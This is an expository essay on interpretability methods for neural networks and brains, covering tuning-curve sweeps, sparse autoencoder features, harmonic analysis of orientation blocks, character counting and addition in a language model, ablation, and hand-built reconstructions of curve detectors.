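A neuron's least activating image adds little if it is just the opposite of the most activating one. Karantzas and colleagues simulated a V1 simple cell as a weighted sum of pixels, and its least activating images had the preferred orientation with the stripes shifted, as the weights would predict. A simulated complex cell, which ignores phase, had no consistent least activating images. In V4, by contrast, Gondur and colleagues found that a neuron's anti-preferred feature gave little information about its preferred one. A model trained only on the most activating images predicted responses to other photographs less well than one trained on both the most and least activating images. For these neurons, the optimized image leaves out about half of what they are selective for.

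Words can describe both ends of a neuron's response range surprisingly well. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues had a language model summarize what the 15 most and 15 least activating photographs for each neuron had in common, then had an image generator draw new pictures from the summaries. In V4, the pictures meant to excite pushed 96.1% of the digital twins above the 95th percentile of their responses to photographs, and the pictures meant to suppress pushed 97.6% below the 5th, compared with about 10% for random photographs. The study used the same twins to select the photographs and test the new pictures, so any error in a twin could go unnoticed. In V1, the suppressing pictures succeeded for only 56% of neurons. One possible reason is that the same description can fit both extremes, as "vertical stripes" does for the simulated simple cell's best and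 worst images.

Rectification hides the low end of an artificial unit's response range. If a unit's pre-activations are normally distributed around zero, their skewness is 0, but setting the negative values to zero raises it to about 1.6. Part of the gap between ResNet50 and V4 may therefore come from reading the units after rectification. Reading them earlier might not make the two match, however. Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of ResNet50 values, and their predictions were worse with the values before rectification than with those after it. They concluded that the stimuli that suppress the network's units are not the ones that suppress V4 neurons.

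An experimenter can look for a unit's anti-preferred stimuli by minimizing its pre-activation. These stimuli matter even though the next layer never receives a negative value, because a suppressing pattern can cancel the unit's response to a preferred pattern in the same image.

### What people learn from optimized images

The usefulness of an optimized image also depends on what people can predict from it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict a channel's activations after seeing images that strongly activate it. People were right 82% of the time with optimized images, compared with 50% for guessing. Natural images that strongly activated the same channel helped significantly more, and also made people faster and more confident. This held for both experts and lay people,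 and in most layers. With only one optimized image for reference, accuracy was 65%.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) used a harder task, in which participants predicted how an intervention, such as covering part of a photograph, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with optimized images and 60% of the time without any images showing what strongly activates the unit. Simpler aids, such as natural examples, helped about as much as the optimized images.

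The small gain makes sense because the task depends on how quickly the response falls as the match gets worse. Suppose units A and B have identical optimized images, and covering part of the preferred pattern lowers the match from 1 to 0.75. Unit A's response drops from 10 to 7.5, while unit B's drops to 0. A tuning curve measured with partly covered patterns would distinguish them. The curves may or may not help people make better predictions about photographs. An experimenter could test this by giving some participants the curves and others the images.

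Showing the images that a neuron responds to least may also help people predict its responses, though perhaps not in artificial networks. In a similar task, Gondur and colleagues found that people relied on these anti-preferred images to predict the responses of V4 neurons, but not those of units inside a network.

### Cause and correlation

Defenders of optimized images, including Olah and colleagues in their work on curve detectors, argue that these images show what causes a unit to fire, while photographs show only what tends to be present when it fires.

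An optimized image is some evidence of what drives a unit, because the search alters the image and keeps the changes that increase the unit's activation. But the search changes the whole image at once, so the result doesn't show which parts the unit needs, which would be enough alone, or which contributed only a little. Researchers needed plain drawings to show that an arc alone was enough to activate the curve detectors.

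A sweep is an intervention, as image optimization is, but it is more controlled. If two stimuli differ only in orientation and a deterministic unit responds to them with 10 and 4, the change in orientation caused the difference. The sweep therefore shows cause at least as well as the optimized image does, and it also measures the size of the effect. An experimenter can still misidentify the cause. For example, Conv2-113 in AlexNet appeared to prefer a sharp projection, but it was probably responding to the long edges beside it. Distinguishing these explanations requires a second sweep that varies the edges and the projection independently.

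Neither method guarantees that the same cause operates in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, question how reliable optimized images are, and an invented unit shows how serious the problem could be:

$$f(x) = \big(1 - s(x)\big)\,a(x) + s(x)\,b(x)$$

Suppose a unit responds only to fur in photographs, but responds to stripes in images that look nothing like photographs. A search that starts from random pixels will increase the stripe response and may produce a perfect picture of stripes. The stripes cause the unit to fire in that image, but they don't explain how it responds to photographs.

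Drawn stimuli have this problem too, because a white bar on a black background is also very unlike a photograph. The unit could respond strongly to drawn stripes and have a tidy orientation curve for them even if stripes in photographs had no effect on it. To check, the experimenter can add stripes to photographs that don't excite the unit and remove them from photographs that do, then compare the changes in response with those in the drawings. If adding stripes to a photograph has no effect, the curve describes the unit's behaviour only for drawings.

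## Choosing what to measure: neurons, learned features or groups of directions

Most of the tuning curves so far describe single units, but a polysemantic unit may be the wrong thing to measure, because one curve describes only one of its functions. For example, if the network represents cats by a pattern of activity across several units, it makes more sense to measure the response of the whole pattern.

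### How a layer can hold more features than units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by assigning each feature to a combination of units. Such a combination is a direction in the space of the layer's activations. Suppose a layer has four units and represents each of six features by activating a different pair. When the feature for units 1 and 2 is present, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). A later unit can detect it by computing

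$$\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

This gives 1 for the right pair and 0 for the other five, so four units can represent six features unambiguously as long as only one is present at a time. If the feature for units 1 and 2 occurs together with the feature for units 3 and 4, all four units are active and all six detectors fire. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. It also makes the units polysemantic, since each unit in this example helps represent three features.

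A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations. It has two steps:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first step turns a layer's activations $x$ into feature activations $f_i$, and the second rebuilds the layer as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$. There are usually several times as many features as units. In the standard version, training minimizes

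$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this sparsity penalty. Other versions limit the number of active features directly. For example, Bozoukov (2025) allowed 32 at a time in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*.

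Like a unit, a feature has an activation for every input, so the experimenter can run the same sweep and plot the feature's response. But unlike units, which are part of the network itself, features depend on how the researcher trained the autoencoder.

### Running the curve sweep on features

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ImageNet photographs. She then showed the network synthetic curves with a range of orientations and radii, as in the original study of curve detectors, and recorded the responses of features from mixed3b. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those units, and the radial tuning curves show that these features fill several of the gaps.

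An autoencoder can produce a feature that peaks between the peaks of two units without finding anything new. If two units have bell-shaped curves with a $\sigma$ of 20° and peaks 36° apart, their summed response is 1.33 midway between the peaks and 1.20 at each peak. Subtracting 1.2 and rectifying leaves a narrow curve centred between them. This operation cannot fill a true gap, where both units barely respond, so a strong response there must draw on other units. Features that fill gaps are therefore more interesting than features that subdivide a well-covered range.

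The heights of the curves are harder to compare. Gorton plotted responses in standard deviations, so a weak response from a feature that rarely fires could look strong. She also showed only some of the new curve features, as examples, and did not measure how completely the features cover the circle.

The clearest example of a polysemantic unit being split into separate features is mixed3b unit 359, one of the layer's double curve detectors. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features: one for each of its two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

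This pattern fits her suspicion. Suppose each curve adds an activation of length 1, in directions at right angles to each other. If both curves are present, the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 with two separate features, but only √2 ≈ 1.41 with one double-curve feature pointing between them. If just one curve is present, its own feature describes it exactly with a penalty of 1, while the double-curve feature can't describe it exactly. A stronger penalty should therefore favour the double-curve feature if the curves usually occur together and the single features if they usually occur apart. The result suggests that they usually occur apart, but it covers only one unit at three penalty settings, and the double-curve feature did not disappear.

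Another unit, mixed3b 376, responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. The two would have similar tuning curves for boundary orientation, so a second sweep that varied the texture would be needed to tell them apart. It would also be more plausible to claim that the general feature's response doesn't depend on surface appearance than to claim this of the original unit.

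In mixed3b, Gorton trained the autoencoder on only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one with 5 × 5 windows. She later found that features spread across branches more than she had expected. Curve features were among the most concentrated in that branch, so training on it alone is probably less of a problem for them than for other features. But even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their weight there.

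### One block for every orientation

A sparse autoencoder has to divide a continuous property such as orientation among separate features. Fel and colleagues argue that this division comes from the method and that InceptionV1 represents curve orientation as one continuous loop. Their alternative, a block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

Each $D_g$ is a set of directions, and $z_g$ is a list of numbers, one for each direction. The method limits how many blocks are active but lets the numbers within an active block take any value, positive or negative. The norm $\|z_g\|$ measures how strongly the block responds, and the ratios between the numbers can show which version of the pattern is present.

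Suppose a block has two directions and responds to a curve at angle $\theta$ with $(10\cos\theta,\, 10\sin\theta)$. The two numbers together determine the orientation exactly, but the size of the response is 10 at every angle, so a tuning curve of size alone would be flat and make the block look insensitive to orientation. The experimenter therefore has to plot both the size of the response and its position within the block. The peak of either number on its own means little, because rotating the pair of directions by 45° would move both peaks by 45° without changing what the block represents.

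When Fel and colleagues rotated drawn curves through 360 degrees, one block in InceptionV1 stayed active at every orientation. They had given the block 16 directions, far more than it needs to represent a plain circle, so they split its response into harmonics to see how it used the extra directions.

Any curve that repeats every 360° is a constant plus a sum of waves:

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + \sum_{\omega = 1}^{\infty} A_\omega \cos\big(\omega(\theta - \theta_\omega)\big)$$

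The first harmonic ($\omega = 1$) rises and falls once per turn, the second twice, and the third three times. A narrow peak needs many more harmonics than a broad, smooth curve, which needs little beyond the first. Each harmonic, with amplitude $A_\omega$, contributes $A_\omega^2/2$ to the variance of the curve. The echo example for the curve detectors, $2\cos\theta + 3\cos 2\theta$, has 4/13 (31%) of its variance in the first harmonic and 9/13 (69%) in the second. The variance of a block is the sum of the variances of all its numbers.

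The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. The first distinguishes all directions around the circle, the second is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy, and the third repeats every 120°. Fel and colleagues connect the second harmonic to the curve units' echoes.

They also plotted each harmonic separately and found loops that wind around once, twice and three times. The mathematics guarantees this winding, so it is not additional evidence. In any network, the part of the response that repeats three times per turn will trace its path three times.

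Fourier analysis can find some power in any harmonic, even in noise, so Fel and colleagues built a null baseline. They kept only the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal total variance, and passed the result through the same block. In the output, the second and third harmonics each accounted for 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real response. So neither the block nor this kind of noise produces the higher harmonics.

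### What the harmonics can and cannot decide

One weakness of the null baseline is that its noise was independent at each of 1,800 orientations, 0.2° apart, so the noise's power was spread thinly over hundreds of harmonics. Almost any smooth departure from a plain circle would put far more power in the second and third harmonics. In particular, the baseline doesn't test the most obvious alternative, a set of separate units with bell-shaped tuning curves.

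Such units also produce a closed loop, because after a full turn of the curve all their responses are back where they started. If the units have identical bell-shaped curves with width $\sigma$ in radians, the power in each harmonic is

$$P_\omega \propto e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

Shifting a curve doesn't change the size of its waves, so the formula doesn't include the units' preferred orientations, and gaps in the family can't affect the percentages.

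The comparison with this formula is a new calculation and does not come from Fel and colleagues. Matching the ratio of 59 to 18 requires

$$e^{-3\sigma^2} = \frac{18}{59}, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.63 \text{ radians} \approx 36^\circ$$

On the same scale, the third harmonic should then be about 2.5%, but the measured value is 12%, so identical bell-shaped units do not reproduce the block's response. The table includes the block's input and a mixed population. Half the units in that population have a $\sigma$ of 17°, and the other half have a $\sigma$ of 70° and peaks 60% as high.

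| Percentage of variance | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Input to the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| First harmonic plus noise (null baseline) | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Calculated: identical units, scaled to match the block's first harmonic | 59 | 18 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Calculated: units of two widths | 59 | 19 | 12 | 6 |

The block's input is a fairer comparison because the block can strengthen some harmonics relative to others. Identical curves with a $\sigma$ of 24° match the input's first two harmonics but predict about 11% for the third, compared with the measured 16.8%, so a smaller gap remains.

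The two-width population comes close to all four of the block's percentages. Its widths were chosen to fit, and nobody has shown that InceptionV1 contains such a population. But separately tuned units can produce these harmonics, so we can't determine from the percentages whether the units are fragments of one representation. The sweep does rule out a plain circle and a set of identical bell curves, and it shows that a single block can describe every orientation.

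InceptionV1 rectifies each unit separately, so the division into units affects what the network computes. The division into autoencoder features doesn't affect the computation, and changing the autoencoder's penalty can change it. Fel and colleagues' claim that the fragments are artefacts of the method is therefore more persuasive for features than for units.

Their other evidence for blocks comes from artificial data and from DINOv3, a vision transformer. In artificial data made by adding together points from known curves and surfaces, blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each component, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. This is a fair test of whether the method works when its assumption holds, but it doesn't show whether the assumption holds in InceptionV1. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions described the activations in fewer bits than single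 directions did. The same comparison on InceptionV1's curve responses would show whether blocks describe those in fewer bits too.

### Counting characters in a line

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. Tokens don't show how many characters they contain. Even so, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, can learn the width of a text from its first lines and start a new line when the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a sweep to find out how the model counts characters.

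They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. Then they averaged each learned feature's activation over all tokens with the same character count, meaning the number of characters since the last line break. Among 10 million features, they found ten with smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The curves became wider at higher counts, as tuning curves for number do in animals.

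In ordinary text, the researchers had seen dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but the differences between them became clear only with the synthetic text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the setup in openly available models and also found hill-shaped tuning curves for position. The automatic descriptions of those features, which a language model writes from examples of text that activates them, often did not mention their role in counting.

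Averaging over ordinary prose doesn't isolate the character count, because a line with more characters usually has more tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' analysis of the model's weights suggests that the model first estimates the count as roughly the number of tokens times an average length of four characters, then corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Varying only the token lengths, with the number of tokens fixed, would show how complete the correction is.

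The average activations for the 150 counts lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and this curve as two descriptions of the same thing. A linear readout predicts the count very well ($R^2$ = 0.985), but a readout can succeed by using only one part of a curved representation, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

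The curved path gives another possible explanation for echoes. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate detector for each count, the responses fell away from the preferred count and then partly recovered, an effect they call ringing. They show that it arises when a model packs many values into few dimensions. For values on a circle, suppose five dimensions hold a constant and the first two harmonics in equal strength. The response at a distance $\theta$ from the preferred value is then

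$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

This is 1 at the preferred value, falls to −0.25 at about 105°, and rises to 0.2 at 180°. A small second peak can therefore result from compression and need not mean that the unit or feature has a second function.

In one test of the representation, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count-carrying directions from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere, which suggests that the model uses these directions mainly to predict line breaks.

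Next they used a passage with a limit of 50 characters. The current line had 42, and the next word needed ten more, so the model correctly predicted a line break. They replaced the average activation for the current count with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Changing only the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the tuning curves because it shows that the model uses the representation found in the sweep. However, the six directions were tested together, so the result does not show the role of any one of the ten features.

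Unusual text can disrupt the count in ways that tuning curves measured on prose would not have revealed. Inserting the characters @@, which mark positions in records of code changes, made the model less likely to break the line even though the line's length had not changed. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or separators.

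### A tuning curve over pairs of numbers

In 2025, researchers studied addition in the same model by varying two properties of the prompt. They gave it all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign as a square heat map. A diagonal stripe on the map means that the feature responds to a particular sum, a horizontal or vertical stripe that it responds to one of the numbers, and a regular grid of points that it responds to particular final digits.

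The model used two main groups of features to add 36 and 59. One group worked with the numbers' approximate sizes and led to a sum near 92. The other worked with their final digits, and included a feature that fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together, the two groups gave the answer, 95.

The features for pairs of digits are there for a mathematical reason. Before rectification, a feature that reads both numbers directly gets a total $p(a) + q(b)$, so

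$$\big[p(1)+q(4)\big] + \big[p(2)+q(3)\big] = \big[p(1)+q(3)\big] + \big[p(2)+q(4)\big]$$

If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. So a feature cannot detect a sum of exactly 5 in one step, and the pair features provide the intermediate step.

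To test the two groups, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features' activations. Reversing the feature for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits the proposed mechanism, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But reversing the feature for a final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from the same mechanism, so the account is incomplete. Reversal is also a stronger change than silencing, and may push the model into states it never reaches by itself.

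The heat map includes every pair of numbers in its range for that form of prompt, but it leaves out most of what the 6-and-9 feature does. The researchers also found the feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations, where adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding gives the year of publication. Replacing it with a feature for two final 9s changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998. They found these uses by looking through ordinary text, not by extending the sweep.

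With numbers, as with curves, researchers must choose whether to measure separate features or one continuous shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three other language models represent numbers along a helix, and its interventions gave evidence that the models use the helix to add. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14, and converting the result to February. The numbers lie on circles in the model's activations.

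A feature for numbers ending in 6 fits the helix description well because its tuning curve repeats every ten numbers. But the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which periodic components don't describe. So even for one task in one model, it isn't clear whether to measure separate features or a single helix.

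## From a tuning curve to what the unit does in the network

The tuning curve of a single unit or learned feature doesn't show what later layers do with the response. Two units with identical curves can push the network's output in opposite directions, and a third with the same curve can have little or no effect if its outgoing weights are close to zero.

### Edge-like units that measure curvature

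In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small network to infer a surface's curvature from gradual changes in brightness across it. *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) describes the experiment in more detail.

The network had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. Each input unit compared the brightness of a small spot with that of its surroundings, as many cells in the retina do. The 2,000 training images showed matte surfaces lit from various directions. They contained no sharp boundaries, so shading was the only cue. The output units had to signal the surface's strongest and weakest curvatures and the direction in which it curved most. After about 40,000 image presentations, their correlation with the correct values averaged 0.9.

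Most of the hidden units developed oriented regions of positive and negative weights, much like the excitatory and inhibitory strips that Hubel and Wiesel mapped in cats. A physiologist recording from one of these units would have found a preference for bars or edges at a particular angle and might well have called it an edge detector, even though the training images contained no object edges.

The outgoing weights suggested other functions. Some hidden units connected mainly to outputs for one direction of curvature, whatever its strength. Others distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones and had little preference for direction. A few, with round receptive fields, distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller one. Lehky and Sejnowski call a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, and argue that the unit's function depends on both its receptive field and its projective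 field.

The output units are an even clearer example, because the training task defined their function, which was to signal curvature. When the researchers tested them with bars of light, all of them had orientation tuning curves and were also sensitive to the length of the bar. These curves were accurate, but it would have been wrong to call the units "bar detectors".

The experiment shows that the responses of cells in the visual cortex to bars are compatible with measuring curvature, but not that the cells actually measure it. Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing the cells with shaded surfaces. Repeated training runs produced the same three types of hidden unit, so the result did not depend on a particular set of starting weights.

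The outgoing weights were unusually easy to interpret because they led straight to outputs with known meanings. In a deep network, a unit's outgoing weights usually lead to more hidden units, which the researcher also has to understand. Olah (2020) estimated in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, so tracing a unit's outgoing weights will often lead to units that nobody has explained.

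### Tuning curves in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers. They simulated the chip as it started up three video games. They treated a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen.

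A few of the chip's 3,510 transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clear peak. The paper shows five of them, and none was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of a game.

They also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Those 385 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and another did not, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

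The researchers also looked at groups of transistors, reducing the chip's activity to six components. Some components closely followed the clock that times the chip's operations or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes information.

The chip experiment is only loosely analogous to a stimulus sweep, because pixel brightness is an output of the chip and the researchers did not vary it themselves. It is more like plotting a unit's activation against a network's answers to a collection of photographs. The stage of the game could also change along with the brightness, and a controlled sweep prevents such changes. But even a perfect sweep shows only that the property affects the unit, so the unit's effect on the output remains unknown.

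The removal results don't transfer directly to trained networks either. About 44% of the transistors were individually essential to all three games, but Barrett and colleagues report that researchers have removed more than 85% of a network's parameters with minimal loss of performance. Jonas and Kording also suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. Synthetic stimuli allow a similar test in a network, because the experimenter can remove a unit and measure how the network's responses change for inputs that differ in only one property.

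Lindsay argues that trained networks are a better place than a chip to test neuroscience's tools. Their units compute weighted sums followed by a nonlinear step, which is closer to what neurons do. She also considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task, because researchers studying a chip may credit a method with leading them to an answer they already had. She proposes using the method to form a hypothesis about the network, then running an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

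### Does sharper tuning mean a larger effect?

The most direct experiment of this kind is ablation, in which the researcher silences a unit and measures the change in the output. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues that compared the effect of ablating a unit with its class selectivity, or how strongly it favours one category of image. A common index is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

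where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred category and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. Most units had little effect on accuracy, and selective units were about as likely to be important as unselective ones.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single category. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common categories, misclassifying every example of one lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the largest drop in accuracy for any one category. The correlation between selectivity and this drop was about 0.22, so selectivity accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for one category, but many were unimportant.

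Lindsay cites this line of work, including her 2018 study with Miller and a 2020 paper by Leavitt and Morcos, as evidence that the tuning of single units matters far less than neuroscientists' emphasis on it suggests. In some cases, strong selectivity is even associated with worse performance.

An invented classifier shows how tuning and effect can come apart. Unit 1 responds with 10 to dogs and 2 to cats, and unit 2 responds with 6 to dogs and 5 to cats. Their selectivity scores are 0.67 and 0.09. The network computes

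$$D = 0.1\,a_1 + 2\,a_2 - 11.6$$

and answers "dog" if $D$ is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The gradient of $D$ with respect to a unit's activation is how much $D$ changes for each unit of activation, which is 0.1 for unit 1 and 2 for unit 2. A researcher who looked for important units by their tuning would choose unit 1, while one who used the gradient would choose unit 2.

| Condition | $D$ for dogs | $D$ for cats |
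|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Unit 1 set to 0 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Unit 2 set to 0 | −10.6 | −11.4 |
| Unit 1 set to its average, 6 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Unit 2 set to its average, 5.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Unit 2 has the larger effect under either ablation method, because its outgoing weight is 20 times as large. But the method changes how important the unit seems. Setting it to 0 makes the network classify every dog as a cat, mostly because the rest of the network is calibrated for an input of 5 or 6. Setting it to its average removes only the information about which animal is present, and the network still classifies both animals correctly, though with a smaller margin.

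Research on pruning, which shrinks networks by removing unimportant parts, has looked for better predictors of importance than selectivity. According to Barrett and colleagues, one of the best is the sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights. This sum can only be a rough guide because, like a raw activation, it depends on an arbitrary scale factor.

These results concern selectivity for object categories, so they don't show that tuning to orientation or curvature is unimportant. A curve detector might respond to dozens of categories and score low on class selectivity while helping the network recognize all of them. Ablating single units can also make them seem less important than they are. If two units do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, even though removing both would seriously impair the network.

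Olah gives an example in which a unit's tuning does match its effect on the network. When his team removed a unit in InceptionV1 that detects the head and neck of animals facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. This is more convincing than the Donkey Kong transistor example because the unit's tuning predicts which images the network should misclassify. A researcher could measure how specific the effect is by comparing the network's errors on photographs and their mirror images.

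### How the weights build a curve detector

The incoming weights can show why a unit has its tuning curve. The best-studied case is the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Units in the first layer respond to small patches of stripes. Later layers combine these units into detectors of short, rough lines, then of cleaner lines and small curves, and finally into the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each step, a unit has positive weights from units whose preferred orientation matches the direction of its own curve at that point.

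An invented unit for an upright arch takes input from three positions. The arch's outline rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so the unit has a weight of 1 from the rising-line detector on the left, the level-line detector in the middle and the falling-line detector on the right. In the last column, it also has a weight of −1 from the falling-line detector on the left and the rising-line detector on the right.

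| Stimulus | Positive weights only | With negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Upright arch | 3 | 3 |
| Straight level line | 1 | 1 |
| Upside-down arch | 1 | −1 |

The positive weights explain why a curve detector responds weakly to a straight edge, but by themselves they also produce an echo. The negative weights remove the echo and leave the other two responses unchanged. The real units have many more inputs, but a researcher who read only their positive weights could also wrongly predict an echo.

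Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) make a broader version of this argument in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*. They say that describing a unit as a sum of parts, such as a rabbit detector built from detectors of ears, eyes and legs, leaves out the negative weights, which make up about half the weights in a typical network. Because rectification cuts off negative values, inhibition mainly determines which of the stimuli that excite a unit can still make it fire, rather than mirroring excitation. They supported this with experiments removing inhibitory connections.

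### Writing the weights by hand

If researchers understand how a unit works, they should be able to build a replacement. Jonas and Kording mention this as one standard for understanding part of a brain. To meet it, researchers must describe the part's inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them well enough to substitute a synthetic component.

For *Curve Circuits*, one of the researchers built curve detectors with a small Python program that set the weights of an artificial network without copying the learned ones. Olah describes the result as a reimplementation of hundreds of units over five layers. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but many of its units are rotated copies of one another, so the same rule can set the weights for a whole family. This reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

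The researchers then ran the same sweep of drawn curves on both sets of units. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-built units' responses approximated those of the natural units across a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, because a mistake in any of the five layers could have spoiled the tuning curves. It shows that combining lines along a tangent is enough to produce this tuning.

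The match doesn't show that the learned weights use only this method. Many sets of weights can produce similar curves for one family of drawings, just as two units can share an optimized image. The hand-built units were also less robust to changes in colour and texture, so they probably differ from the learned units more on photographs than on plain drawings. The program left out some learned weights that presumably provide that robustness.

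A more demanding test replaces the natural units with the hand-built ones inside InceptionV1 and measures how well it still classifies photographs. The result needs two comparisons, one with the intact network and one with the curve units removed:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{replaced}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 70% in the intact network, 66% without the curve units and 69% with the replacements. The replacements then recover three quarters of the loss. Reporting only the 69% would make them look almost perfect, but a network with no curve units at all would already score 66%.

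### When a replacement works for the wrong reason

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a replacement works like the original. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removed most of the connections leading to an output unit and scored how well the remaining circuit could stand in for that unit. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the score with all connections intact. But many circuits exceeded the intact score, and at their best they reached a median of 188% of it, with 13.3% of the connections left.

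A pruned circuit that does much better than the full network is not a faithful copy of it. The study suggests that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways, and that pruning removes some of this interference. If so, the pruned circuit detects the category well but poorly describes how the full network handles an image that activates several pathways at once.

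Language models present a similar problem. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained models in which only a small fraction of the weights were nonzero, then pruned them to find the circuit needed for a narrow task. These circuits were much easier to interpret than those of ordinary models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. Whenever researchers select a circuit for its performance, they risk finding a part of the model that can do the task rather than the part that normally does it.

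To check whether a replacement is faithful, researchers can compare more than the final answer. The replacement should make the same mistakes as the original, respond similarly to stimuli outside the task, and change in the same way when the researcher alters an earlier unit.

### An order for the checks

The five kinds of evidence support different claims. They are most useful in roughly the order shown in the table, because each can provide a prediction for the next.

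| Check | Claim it can support | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve | The property changes the unit's response to these stimuli | The curve is flat, or a second sweep shows that another property explains it |
| Incoming weights | These earlier units produce the tuning | The weights predict a different curve from the measured one |
| Outgoing weights | The next layer can use the response for a particular purpose | The strongest connections lead to units with no relation to that purpose |
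| Ablation | The output depends on this unit for these inputs | Unrelated inputs suffer just as much |
| Reconstruction | The description is complete enough to replace the unit | Accuracy doesn't recover, or the replacement behaves differently elsewhere |

For example, we can predict from the curve detectors' tuning that they should receive positive weights from detectors of lines along the tangent. They should in turn connect to units that detect larger shapes with curved outlines, such as the circle detectors that Olah and colleagues describe as built from curves. If the network uses the curve detectors to detect circles, removing them should weaken its responses to circles more than to squares. Running the ablation before making these predictions would give a list of impaired categories but no prediction to compare it with.

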